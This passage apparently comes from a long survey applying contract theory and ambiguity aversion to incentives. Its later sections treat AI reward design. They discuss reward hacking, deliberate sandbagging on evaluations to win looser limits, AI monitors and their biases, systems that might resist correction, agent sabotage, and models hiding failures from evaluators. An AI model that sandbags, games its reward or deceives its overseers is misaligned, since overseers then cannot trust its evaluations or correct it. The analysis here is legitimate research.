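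Kellner looks for an equilibrium in which both agents work, but there may be others. In the example, the agents could both shirk and still receive 30 each on average, and neither would want to work alone. To rule this out, the principal would have to widen the gap between the winner's and loser's pay from 40 to nearly 67, which would make the loser's pay negative. Tournaments also lose their advantage if each agent suspects that his task is harder than his colleague's, since his chance of winning then becomes ambiguous.

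Kellner suggests that tournaments suit white-collar workers better than blue-collar ones, because people who repeat the same task for years learn how effort affects results. Large firms commonly use promotions as prizes, which fits this view, though promotions also help firms put the right people in the right jobs.

### How people choose between contracts

Kellner and Riener (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion as a reason to choose tournaments*, tested the theory by letting participants choose between a tournament and an individual contract. Participants knew the distribution of output in one treatment, and it was ambiguous in the other. Kellner and Riener designed the contracts so that under ambiguity, an ambiguity-averse person should typically choose the tournament and an ambiguity-neutral person the individual contract, however risk-averse they were. As the theory predicts, a larger share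 chose the tournament under ambiguity than when they knew the distribution. These choices show which scheme people prefer, but not whether a principal would get more effort or profit from it. The paper was published as *The effect of ambiguity aversion on reward scheme choice* (Kellner and Riener, 2014).

The prediction is open to dispute. *Effects of Ambiguous Common Uncertainty*, a later study of employees' preferences between contracts, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that employees will avoid relative pay when the uncertainty they share is ambiguous and favour it when the odds are known. The reasoning is that people want compensation for ambiguity, just as they do for a noisy performance measure. In Kellner's tournament, however, the shared ambiguity cancels out, so employees need no compensation for it. The hypothesis is more plausible if employees do not notice that the ambiguity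 cancels out, or doubt that the uncertainty affects everyone equally.

A principal's gain from ambiguity aversion also depends on how common it is among agents. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 experimental studies of Ellsberg's problems and found that, on average, slightly more than half of participants were classed as ambiguity-averse. This is a problem for a principal who uses a vague contract. In the example with results A and B, an agent who is neutral to ambiguity and thinks both rules equally likely would specialise, leaving the principal with only 62.5 on average. The clear contract brings her 100, so at least 60 per cent of agents would have to respond as the theory assumes for the vague one to do better. Even people classed as ambiguity-averse in experiments may be less cautious than the model's maxmin agent.

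## What changes when the relationship lasts and the principal can learn?

A principal who employs an agent for years can motivate him with promises of future pay. If the ambiguity persists, how strong these incentives should be depends on how much she already owes him and on which of them is cautious. She also sees how her contracts perform, and can sometimes rely on this evidence instead of planning for the worst case. But she learns quickly only if she already knows most of the technology or considers only linear contracts. Her task is harder if the agent is also learning or misunderstands his situation.

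### Promised pay

In a long contract, the principal tracks the agent's continuation value, W. This is the value today of everything he can still expect from the contract, minus his effort costs. She raises W after good results and lowers it after bad ones. She cannot make him pay her, so once W reaches zero she has no punishment left and ends the contract.

Miao and Rivera study an investor who finances an entrepreneur's project. Over a short time dt, the project's cash flow is

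dY = μa dt + σ dB,

where a is 1 if the entrepreneur works and 0 if he shirks, μ is the mean cash flow from work, and σ dB is random noise. Shirking brings him a private benefit of λμ dt, with λ between 0 and 1. While he works and receives no pay, his continuation value changes by

dW = γW dt + β(dY − μ dt).

The first term is interest at his discount rate, γ. The second raises W by β for each unit of cash flow above its expected level. If he shirks, the cash flow falls by μ dt, so he loses βμ dt in promised pay and gains λμ dt in private benefit. He therefore works if β ≥ λ, which is the incentive constraint.

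In the model without ambiguity, which Peter DeMarzo and Yuliy Sannikov published in 2006, the investor always sets β = λ. A larger β would make W more volatile, increasing the risk that it reaches zero and she has to liquidate a productive project. Because the entrepreneur is more impatient than she is, she defers his pay only until W reaches an upper limit.

### Why the incentive constraint stops binding

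Miao and Rivera's investor has multiplier preferences, while the entrepreneur trusts the model. An imaginary opponent shifts the mean cash flow by g, at a penalty of θg²/(2σ²) per unit of time. Let F(W) be the value of the project to the investor when she owes W. If the cash flow is one unit higher, she gains 1 directly, but W also rises by β, which changes her value by βF′(W). The opponent therefore minimises

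(1 + βF′(W)) g + θg²/(2σ²),

which gives

g = −σ²(1 + βF′(W))/θ.

The investor can reduce the damage by reducing her exposure, 1 + βF′(W). When W is low, F′ is typically positive, because a larger promise moves the project away from liquidation. Raising β would then increase both her exposure and the risk of liquidation, so she keeps it at λ. When W is high, F′ is negative, because a larger promise mostly means a larger debt. A high β now works as a hedge, since bad results reduce what she owes. Where F′ is negative, the best choice is

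β = max{λ, −F′/(F′² − θF″)}.

The curvature F″ reflects how much volatility in W hurts the principal. At the upper limit, F′ = −1 and F″ = 0, so β = 1 and the entrepreneur bears all the cash-flow risk.

In one of their numerical examples, μ is 10, σ is 5, λ is 0.2 and θ is 20. At the point where F peaks, β is 0.2 and the investor acts as if the mean cash flow were 8.75. At the upper limit, β is five times as large as incentives require, and she uses the undistorted mean of 10. In another example, with θ = 6, she is so averse to ambiguity that F curves upwards near zero, which means she would gain from drawing lots to decide whether to end a struggling project.

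A firm can implement this contract with debt, equity and a cash reserve. Once the reserve is large, outside shareholders put in money after good results and receive special dividends after bad ones, which smooths their total dividends. Miao and Rivera connect this with evidence that firms with plenty of cash smooth their dividends the most.

### When effort costs are ambiguous

In *Ambiguity in Dynamic Contracts* (Szydlowski, 2012), the principal does not know how costly effort is to the agent, and the cost may change over time. The agent works when β ≥ η/μ, where η is his cost of effort per unit of time. Suppose μ is 10 and η may be anything from 2 to 6. If β is below 0.6, the agent might shirk, because η could be 6. The principal therefore always sets β = 0.6, although an agent whose true cost is 4 needs only 0.4.

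The assumed cost of effort also determines how fast promised pay grows, because the principal must compensate the agent for his effort. When she already owes him a lot, her worst case is a cost of 6, which makes promised pay grow fastest. When he is close to dismissal, her worst case is a cost of 2, because promised pay then grows slowly and she is more likely to lose a productive agent. An agent whose true cost is 4 therefore receives too much after success and too little after failure, while his incentives are equally strong in both cases. Szydlowski offers this as an explanation for high executive pay and for stock options given to employees who barely affect the firm's results.

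These incentives can still fail near dismissal. The agent may not stay long enough to collect his promised pay, so an extra unit of it is worth less than one unit to him. If his true cost is 4, he works only when that extra unit is worth at least two thirds (4/6) of a unit to him. An agent with a high enough cost shirks when W is low and drifts towards dismissal unless he is lucky.

The assumed cost jumps between 2 and 6 depending on what the principal owes, which is an odd way to treat a trait of the agent. It also depends on timing, since Szydlowski finds that the worst case is always the highest cost if an opponent has to choose the cost before the principal designs the contract.

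### When both sides are cautious

Dumav reaches the opposite conclusion about the strength of incentives, because in his model the agent is averse to both risk and ambiguity. Effort a produces a mean output anywhere between a − κ(a) and a + κ(a), and both parties judge by the worst case. The agent chooses the effort that maximises

β(a − κ(a)) − h(a),

where h(a) is his cost. If κ(a) = 0.2a and h(a) = a²/2, he chooses a = 0.8β. To get an effort of 1, the principal must set β at 1.25 instead of 1.

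This extra exposure is expensive because the agent dislikes risk and now discounts uncertain future pay more heavily. The principal therefore settles for weaker incentives and less effort. Dumav proves this for the case where ambiguity is linear in effort and promised pay is below the level that maximises the principal's profit. Above that level, more ambiguity may strengthen incentives. More ambiguity lowers wages at every level of promised pay.

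So a cautious principal shifts risk to a confident, risk-neutral agent but shields a cautious agent from it. Dumav's effect would be hard to find in pay records because both parties fear low output during employment, so the contract looks exactly like one for a less productive technology without ambiguity.

The parties may instead be unsure how volatile output is. Mastrolia and Possamaï (2018), in *Moral Hazard under Ambiguity*, add this uncertainty to Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model by giving each party a range of volatilities it considers possible. The best contract is linear in output and in its quadratic variation, the running total of its squared changes, which measures how volatile output has been. If the two ranges do not overlap, each party is certain that the other is wrong about volatility, so they can bet on it without limit, and the principal can get as close as she likes to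 her highest conceivable utility.

In Miao and Rivera's model, the investor watches cash flows for years without becoming any more certain. The noise in the cash flows makes this more plausible. If their first example measures time in years, the average cash flow over t years has a standard error of 5/√t. After 16 years this is still 1.25, as large as the error she fears when F peaks. A principal who repeats a short task thousands of times gathers evidence much faster.

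### Measuring the cost of learning

Suppose the principal offers a contract in each of T rounds and observes only the output. Let V(w, t) be her expected payoff from contract w in round t, and let wₜ be the contract she actually offers. Her regret is

R = max over w of Σ V(w, t) − E[Σ V(wₜ, t)].

Cumulative regret, R, is the difference between what the principal would have earned over T rounds with the best single contract, chosen with hindsight, and what she actually earned. If R grows more slowly than T, her average loss per round relative to that contract shrinks towards zero. Minimax regret, by contrast, ranks contracts before any evidence arrives.

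Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, find the slowest rates at which the principal's regret can grow when agents can only work or shirk and differ only in how costly they find effort. The principal knows the distribution of output under each action. If the agents' costs can follow any sequence, the lowest regret she can guarantee grows as T^(2/3). If every agent has the same unknown cost, it grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Neither rate depends on the number of possible outputs.

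The first step is to reduce the search to one number. Let d be the difference between the average pay for working and for shirking. An agent works if his cost is at most d, so for each d the principal needs only the cheapest contract that achieves it. In the running example, this is a bonus of 4d at output 200. She then makes a list of about 1/ε contracts whose average payments rise in steps of ε, and uses a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Her regret is of the order

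√(T/ε) + εT.

The first term is the loss from trying the contracts on the list, and the second is the loss from missing the best contract by up to ε in each round. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) makes both terms T^(2/3).

The steps must be equal in payment rather than in d. Suppose no payment in the running example can exceed 120. To raise d above 30, the principal must also pay at output 100, and each further unit of d costs her 1.25 instead of 1. In other technologies the cost can rise much more steeply, so equal steps in d could skip over good contracts.

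In general, no algorithm can keep the principal's total loss over T rounds below about T^(2/3). Suppose one of 1/ε narrow ranges of contracts is better than the others by ε. Detecting this difference takes about 1/ε² rounds for each range, or 1/ε³ in total. If ε is about T^(−1/3), the search takes all T rounds and the principal loses about ε in most of them, which adds up to about T^(2/3).

If the agent's cost of working is always the same, the principal can find it by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Suppose she knows only that it is between 0 and 50. Output is 200 a quarter of the time if the agent works and never if he shirks, so a bonus of 100 for that output makes him work if his cost is at most 25. If he were working, the probability of 20 rounds without an output of 200 would be 0.3 per cent. She can then test 12.5 if he worked or 37.5 if he shirked, and continue in the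 same way. Once her estimate is close, she adds a small share of her remaining profit, as Burkett and Rosenthal do, so that a slight error does not make him shirk.

All this assumes that each agent considers only the current round. An agent who expected to return could shirk at first to make the principal think he needs higher pay to work hard. The √T result therefore applies better to a stream of similar agents than to one long relationship.

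### How much must the principal already know?

Poiani and colleagues also review earlier bounds. The next table ignores constants and logarithms and scales payoffs so that output is at most 1.

| Setting | Contracts | Regret | Average loss over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two known actions, one unknown cost | Any bounded | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Two known actions, changing costs | Any bounded | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
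| Unknown technology | Linear only | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Known actions, random costs that do not cluster | Any bounded | At most T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Unknown technology, few actions | Any bounded | At most T^(4/5) | 0.06 |
| Unknown technology, many actions, ten outputs | Any bounded | About T^(20/21) | 0.52 |

The bound in the fifth row is weaker than it looks because its full form includes a factor of mⁿ for m outputs and n actions. With ten outputs and two actions, this factor is 100, and the bound is uninformative even after a million rounds. The last row comes from Banghua Zhu and colleagues, whose nearly matching lower bound uses technologies with a huge number of actions.

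Linear contracts are much easier to learn. A larger share never makes the agent produce less, so a share slightly above the best one costs the principal at most the extra share of output. She can try evenly spaced shares without knowing anything about the technology. In the running example she would settle close to a share of 0.28 and keep about 72, whereas the worst-case contract guarantees her 25. If the agent also had a free action that tempted him at low shares, she would see this in her results and settle on a different share.

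This evidence is reliable only while the agent's options stay the same. If he discovers a new trick in round 900,000, the principal can't predict it from the earlier rounds. The benchmark is also only the best linear contract, not the best contract of any kind.

Sylvain Chassang's calibrated contracts, from 2013, use the agent's track record to approximate a benchmark linear contract, which makes the agent share losses as well as gains and is ruled out by limited liability. Suppose a fund manager's share is 20 per cent, and he loses 50 before gaining 50. The benchmark would charge him 10 and then pay him 10, whereas a bonus on gains alone would pay him 10 even though the fund made no net gain. Under a calibrated contract, the principal keeps a running account of what the benchmark would have paid, and adjusts both the manager's pay and the amount of money he manages to keep his actual rewards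 in line with it. Over a long relationship, the principal does nearly as well as under the benchmark. This guarantee needs no prior and holds for any process of returns, including one that changes over time.

### When the agent is learning too

The regret bounds above assume that agents know what their actions produce. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) drop this assumption in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*. In each round, the principal commits to a policy, such as a contract, and the agent responds. Both then see the state of the world, which can vary in any way from round to round.

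If the agent may behave in any way, the principal cannot always achieve vanishing regret, because the agent might react to one early choice by responding badly from then on. Camara and colleagues prove that if the agent has private information, it is not enough to assume that he also has low regret, meaning that he does about as well as he would with the best fixed response to each policy.

A version of one of their examples shows why. A moderate task succeeds only if the agent works, and an impossible one always fails. Success is worth 2 to the principal, and work costs the agent 1. Suppose four tasks in five are moderate and she pays 1.1 for success. An agent who cannot tell the tasks apart expects 0.88 in pay from working, which is less than his cost, so he shirks. One who can tell them apart works on the moderate tasks, gaining 0.1 on each, and the principal keeps 0.9. But if he always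 shirked, he would still do as well as the best fixed response. He could use his knowledge under some contracts and not others, and her past results would then be a poor guide to how a new contract would perform.

Camara and colleagues therefore require the agent to have low "counterfactual internal regret", which means that under each policy he must make full use of any information that his behaviour under other policies would reveal. The principal forecasts the state from past states and picks a policy that works well even if the agent's response is only nearly optimal. She never reacts to his past responses, so he cannot gain by manipulating her.

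Under further conditions on the problem, the principal's regret vanishes if she has access to the agent's information or if he knows no more than she does. If he may know more, the bound on her regret falls only to the gap between the best and worst payoffs that his private information could cause. Experience removes her ambiguity about the world, but she must still plan for the worst case about what the agent knows.

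Hidden actions are also a problem for this model, as Camara and colleagues acknowledge. The state includes what every action would have produced, but as Ghirardato noted, only the action the agent takes produces an outcome that can be observed.

### When the agent has the wrong model

An agent who misjudges what his actions produce can be cheaper to motivate. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks that work yields 200 half the time, when it really does so a quarter of the time. He then expects a bonus of 50 to cover his cost of 25. The bonus costs the principal only 12.5 on average, so she keeps 87.5, which is more than the whole surplus of 75. The agent expects to break even but loses 12.5 on average.

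The agent's pessimism about the best result can also help the principal. Suppose he thinks that work yields 200 only one time in eight and 100 five times in eight. She can then pay him 47.6 when output is 100, which costs her 23.8 on average. In both cases, she pays for the result whose probability he overestimates.

To do this, the principal must know the agent's model. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), the principal knows how the environment works and has a list of models the agent might hold. For each action she might want, she finds the payments that would make the agent choose it under his own model at the lowest true average cost. She starts with the last step of the task and works backwards.

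Yılmaz and colleagues first simulated small random tasks with five states, three actions and three steps, in which the principal knew the agent's model. When that model was wrong, the principal promised more but paid less on average than when both shared the true model. Her payoff was higher, and the agent received less than it expected.

In the learning experiments, the principal started with 300 candidate models and gave them equal probability. In each of 200 episodes, she drew one at random according to their current probabilities, offered the best contract for it, and updated the probabilities after seeing the agent's actions. With three steps per episode, she consistently identified the agent's model. With one step, she sometimes failed, because the agent rarely visited some states and several models predicted the same behaviour. When the agent's model was not among the candidates, her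 estimates did not settle, even though one candidate was very close to the agent's model. Small errors in the estimated probabilities could cause large losses.

The principal in these experiments sees every action, which makes learning much easier than in a hidden-action problem. Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions and theoretical guarantees to future work.

### When both sides learn over many steps

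In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) also lets the principal see the agent's actions, and she can pay for them directly. Neither side knows the environment at first. The aim is to maximise the two parties' combined payoff, so payments between them cancel out.

The principal first looks for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose a given action in a given state. She holds a payment fixed for a batch of episodes, checks how often the agent takes the action, and then raises or lowers the payment, halving the search range each time. Once she has these payments, she uses them to steer the agent while a standard learning algorithm finds the best actions.

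The batches must be long enough for the agent to learn its best response. Otherwise, the principal cannot tell whether the agent rejects an action because the payment is too low or because it is still experimenting. If the agent's regret grows as T^κ, each batch must include about T^α visits to every state, with α between κ and 1. For an agent whose regret grows as √T, α must exceed one half. Helou proves that the average loss in combined payoff then vanishes, as long as exploration keeps reaching every state.

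The accompanying simulation is simpler. An agent that learns by trial and error moves along a line towards a goal. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. Without payments, it usually goes fast. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, it takes the detour more often, pollution falls and the combined payoff rises. Helou set the subsidy in advance, so the two-phase mechanism remains untested.

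## Is a reward function a contract with a learned agent?

A reward function resembles a contract in that a designer uses it to get behaviour she cannot specify directly. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an AI system on rewards, makes actions that earn more reward more likely. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared designing such rewards to writing an incomplete contract, which leaves some circumstances uncovered.

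| In a contract | In training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Designer | She also shapes what the agent wants |
| Agent | Trained policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions | It cannot refuse the contract |
| Payment | Reward | It is free, can be negative and has no natural ceiling |
| Signal | Whatever the evaluation records | None |

One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They find that rewards go wrong for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, covering them all would take too much effort, and some things are impossible to verify or to turn into a workable reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

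People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. A worker paid only for carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, because she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase, so its reward has to specify more than the worker's contract does.

### When reward is free

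An employer who doubles a bonus has less left for herself, but a designer can double a reward at no expense. Evaluating the work may be costly, but the number she feeds to the training algorithm is free. (A company that buys text from an AI provider still pays real money, so the ordinary theory applies to it.)

Suppose the agent in the running example is a learned agent and the designer keeps all the output. Its cost of 25 for working stands for whatever makes it reluctant to work. If its reward is α times output, it can secure 100α − 25 by working. A free action tempts it only if its mean output is at least

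100 − 25/α,

so this is the designer's guarantee. It is 50 when α is 0.5, 75 when α is 1 and 97.5 when α is 10. In Carroll's model, a larger share left the principal with less of the output, which is why one half was best. Here a larger α is always better.

The shape of the reward still matters. The next table shows the mean output that each of three reward schemes guarantees as the designer raises the reward for an output of 200.

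| Reward at output 200 | Proportional to output | Only at output 200 | Same for any positive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 45 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 49.5 | 74.8 |

No scheme can guarantee more than 100, because the agent may have only the known actions. A proportional reward can guarantee an amount as close to 100 as the designer likes, so she gains almost nothing by drawing the reward at random. The other two schemes guarantee much less, however large the reward, because the agent can produce less and still collect as much reward as it would by working.

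The result for a principal who knows only mean outputs also holds. Any α above 0.28 makes the agent work, whereas a reward given only when output is 200 may fail however large it is, since work might always yield 100. Measurement problems also remain. If the designer can measure only 81 of the 100 units that work yields, her guarantee can approach 81 but not exceed it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system the true human utility function to selling the project to the agent. In the example, this means setting α to 1. They suggest moving in that direction by rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For instance, a system that tags photographs for a social network could also lose reward for bad publicity.

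### When training makes the preferences

Economists take the agent's preferences as given and use pay to outweigh them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a "seemingly critical difference" from AI design, where the designer sets the system's goal, which should in principle match her own. If training installed her goal perfectly, there would be no incentive constraint to satisfy. But when the reward differs from what she values, each side does better by its own standard at the other's expense, and the contract models become relevant again.

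The difference grows if the agent can resist correction. An employee may demand compensation for accepting a new contract, and the two sides bargain from the terms of the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful system might similarly need "buying out" of its first reward function, so a designer should choose that function with later changes in mind. They describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

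Another difference is that the agent may not pursue the reward at all. A salesperson earns commission for as long as she works, but a training reward usually stops when training ends, and the system keeps doing what training reinforced. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how strongly behaviour responds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this by changing models' beliefs about what a grader rewards. They found that models sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on.

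Carroll's guarantee can still hold, in weaker form, for an agent that is somewhat bad at maximising reward, as long as there is a lower limit on how well the agent does compared with the known actions. If the agent may fall a tenth short of the payoff it could secure by working, the guarantee in the example approaches 90 instead of 100. If the agent pursues something else that happened to earn reward in training, there is no such limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

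### Actions that do severe harm

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains Carroll's theorem by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. That claim depends on output never being negative. The UK AI Security Institute objects in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, that the theorem therefore excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which the institute says should not be ruled out for AI agents.

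Suppose the agent in the original example, who works for money, also has a free action that yields 200 slightly more than one time in four and otherwise loses 1,000. The principal pays him half of any positive output and nothing after a loss. The action earns him just over 25 on average, so he prefers it to working. The half share guaranteed the principal 25 in the original example, but now she gets 100 about a quarter of the time and loses 1,000 the rest of the time, an average loss of about 725.

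Adding the largest possible loss to output before calculating the agent's share worked for a loss of 21 but no longer helps. The best contract that relies on work would guarantee the principal −207, so she would do better to pay the agent almost nothing and accept the nearly 10 she gets when he shirks. But if unknown actions might give him a private benefit of just 1, her best guarantee falls to about −53, and she should not hire him.

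With free rewards, the designer can penalise losses at the same rate as she rewards output. Her guarantee again approaches 100, because the floor on payments had caused the collapse. But she can penalise only losses that the evaluation records. If an action could do 1,000 of unrecorded damage, her guarantee would be no better than −900, whatever the reward. Training also penalises only what the agent does during training, so it does little to prevent a disaster that happens once, after deployment.

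AISI instead asks for the best trade-off between making harm less likely and keeping the model useful. A pure worst-case rule can't identify that trade-off because the rule doesn't depend on how likely the harm is.

### Agents that hide their abilities

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do, but she assigns subjective probabilities to both. The agent first makes a report, which can be any behaviour that affects its later treatment, such as how it performs in an evaluation. The designer then sets rewards or permissions, and the agent acts to maximise its own utility plus the reward. A reward of minus infinity prohibits an action.

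An agent can hide an ability it has, for example by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to prove a revelation principle, which is that anything the designer can achieve with some scheme, she can also achieve with one in which the agent reports truthfully and follows her recommendation. The new scheme recommends whatever the agent would have done under the old one. The agent could have acted out any lie under the old scheme, and would not have gained by it. The new scheme must also deter the agent from combining a lie with disobedience, for example by posing as a weaker model and then ignoring the recommendation.

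The first application is to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in evaluations. Suppose a system buys supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system observes the right amount but prefers to spend a fixed sum more, which is its bias. The designer can set a spending limit, and her loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

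| | Most the model can spend | Bias | Best limit if the designer knew the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: weaker model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Case 1: stronger model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Case 2: weaker model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Case 2: stronger model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In case 1, the stronger model would fail the test to get the looser limit. If the two models are equally likely, the designer can do no better than ignore the test and set a limit of 0.71 for both. In case 2, the stronger model gains nothing by failing the test and the weaker one cannot pass it, so the designer does as well as if she knew which model she had.

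The general result is that limits must never tighten as demonstrated ability rises. Evaluations are therefore most useful when more capable models are also better aligned. AI companies' safety policies typically require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If those safeguards restrict what a model may do, they give it a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues add that a model can underperform without planning to, because repeated selection can favour whatever behaviour escapes detection.

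This is not a maxmin model. In case 1, a maxmin designer would set both limits at 0.6, the best limit for the more biased model, even if that model were very unlikely. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown actions for future work.

They also classify what free, unrestricted rewards can do according to what the designer can measure. Below, "state" means the facts that determine which action is right, such as the disease when the action is a treatment.

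| | State not measured | State measured roughly | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not measured | Rewards are useless | Rewards can draw out the agent's information only as far as the rough measure allows | Rewards can draw out what the agent believes about the state, but not its preferences or abilities |
| Action measured roughly | Rewards separate only the actions that the measure separates | Rewards depend on two rough signals | Rewards for roughly measured actions can vary with the state |
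| Action measured exactly | The same rewards apply in every state | Rewards are precise about actions but not about the state | The designer can get her ideal outcome |

The designer can sometimes do better with a second AI system as a monitor. Suppose a weaker system knows the buyer's bias but has its own bias towards spending 0.1 too much. If the monitor chooses the buyer's rewards, it makes the buyer overspend by 0.1, for a loss of 0.01. If it can only approve or reject the buyer, it approves even a buyer with a bias of 0.3, for a loss of 0.09. Limiting the monitor to approval is still better when only 5 per cent of buyers have that bias and the rest have none, because the average loss is then 0.0045.

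Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that produces ideal spending for any monitor whose bias lies within known limits, which resembles a robust contract. Each reward cancels one bias but makes an extreme action, such as spending 1.8, attractive to a buyer with a larger bias, so a monitor that misreports the bias would be worse off. The menu looks fragile, though, because if an honest monitor underestimated the bias by 0.05, the buyer would spend 1.8 one time in twenty.

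### Reward hacking as misdirected effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems. They assume that a task has several aspects of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is fixed. Each aspect improves with effort, at a diminishing rate. If aspect i is worth wᵢ to the designer and earns a reward of rᵢ > 0 when measured, the agent behaves as if its value were

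- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The main proposition is that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into unmeasured aspects, and the designer gets less value overall. In the proof, the ratio of the agent's weight to the true value is 1 − λ for every unmeasured aspect and higher for every measured one, so an agent with a fixed total effort shifts effort towards the measured aspects.

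Suppose the designer measures an answer's fluency but not its accuracy. Each unit of fluency or accuracy is worth 1 to her, each unit of fluency earns the agent a reward of 1, and the amount of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 on fluency and 20 on accuracy, and the designer loses 5 per cent of the value. If λ is 0.1, the split is about 55 to 45 and she loses less than 0.2 per cent. Some distortion is therefore inevitable under these assumptions, though it can be trivial.

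Reward also has no useful role in the model. If the designer could set every reward to zero, the agent would weight all aspects in the right proportions and divide its effort ideally. In practice, a system acquires the designer's goal partly through training on rewards, which the model does not cover.

Wang and Huang propose using the ratio of the agent's weight to the true value as a "distortion index". Designers could estimate it before deployment, because they can compute how a reward model responds to each aspect of an answer. If human raters favour pleasant answers over correct ones, the index predicts flattery. An aspect's index has to be compared with those of the other aspects, so Wang and Huang are wrong to say that a measured aspect gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. If the reward for fluency in the example were 0.8, its index would be 0.9, yet the agent would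 still spend too much effort on it, at 76 units.

Their second proposition concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who can make three checks per tool would cover 55 per cent of the aspects with 10 tools and 6 per cent with 100. The argument that coverage falls is convincing, but it does not follow that reward hacking grows without bound. With every value and reward equal to 1 and λ at 0.5, the designer's loss falls from 4.8 per cent with 10 tools to 2.4 per cent with 100, because an evaluation that covers very little also diverts little effort.

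Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent would gain by making its work harder to evaluate. The signal would then depend on the agent's effort, and adding more checks might not help. They offer only a partial argument for this.

### Rewards that exaggerate

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The designer chooses a reward r(y) for each possible response y to a prompt. The language model then chooses a distribution ρ of responses to maximise

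E[r(y)] − β R(ρ‖ρ₀),

where ρ₀ is its original distribution and R is relative entropy, the same measure of distance as in multiplier preferences. The penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which preserves its fluency, and it acts as the agent's cost of effort. The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

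In one example, a model initially gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, and β is 1. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the model answers neutrally 23 per cent of the time and the user gets 1.23 on average. If she uses rewards of 0 and 3, it answers neutrally 69 per cent of the time and the user gets 1.69. The best reward is therefore not the user's true utility, just as the best payment to a human agent is not usually the whole output.

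If rewards must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best scheme gives B to every response whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Raising the reward for a response makes it more likely and all the others less likely, which helps the user only if that response is better than the current average. The threshold therefore equals the average value the user gets under this scheme.

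This all-or-nothing reward looks more like the textbook bonus than like a linear contract, because the designer has the kind of knowledge Carroll's principal lacks. She can sample the model's original responses and knows the penalty the model incurs for departing from them. Wang and colleagues found the sharp threshold too sensitive in practice and replaced it with a smooth curve.

They tested the smooth version by using it to steer models during text generation, without retraining. In one test, the average score was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the original rewards and 3.33 with the shaped ones. GPT-4 judged the shaped responses at least as good as those from the original rewards in about 67 per cent of comparisons. That figure overstates the advantage because it counts ties as successes.

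The bound B is there because the learned reward may be wrong. Suppose the model in the political example had also originally given a worthless answer 1 per cent of the time, with that share taken from the left-leaning answer, and the reward model scored the worthless answer at 10. If the scores themselves were the rewards, the model would give that answer almost 99 per cent of the time. With the best threshold reward for those scores and B = 3, it would do so about 17 per cent of the time, which is still worse for the user than no steering but much less harmful than using the scores directly.

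A bound also gives the designer a guarantee that needs no prior. No response can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was originally, which is about 20 times when B is 3 and β is 1. A harmful response that the original model gives once in a million would then appear at most about 20 times in a million, however badly the reward model misjudged it. The limit holds exactly only if the model follows the formula, and real training and steering methods just approximate it.

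## How do learned agents behave when rewards see only part of what they do?

Learned agents may hide failures from an evaluator, or waste effort proving that they did good work. A simple model predicts both behaviours. Experiments with language models have since found hidden cheating, though its frequency varies greatly between models and tests.

### Feedback from an evaluator who sees only a log

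Developers train many language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people see only part of what an agent did.

Let s be the true course of events, G(s) its value to the evaluator, and o(s) what she sees of it. She forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and judges by the average value under that belief:

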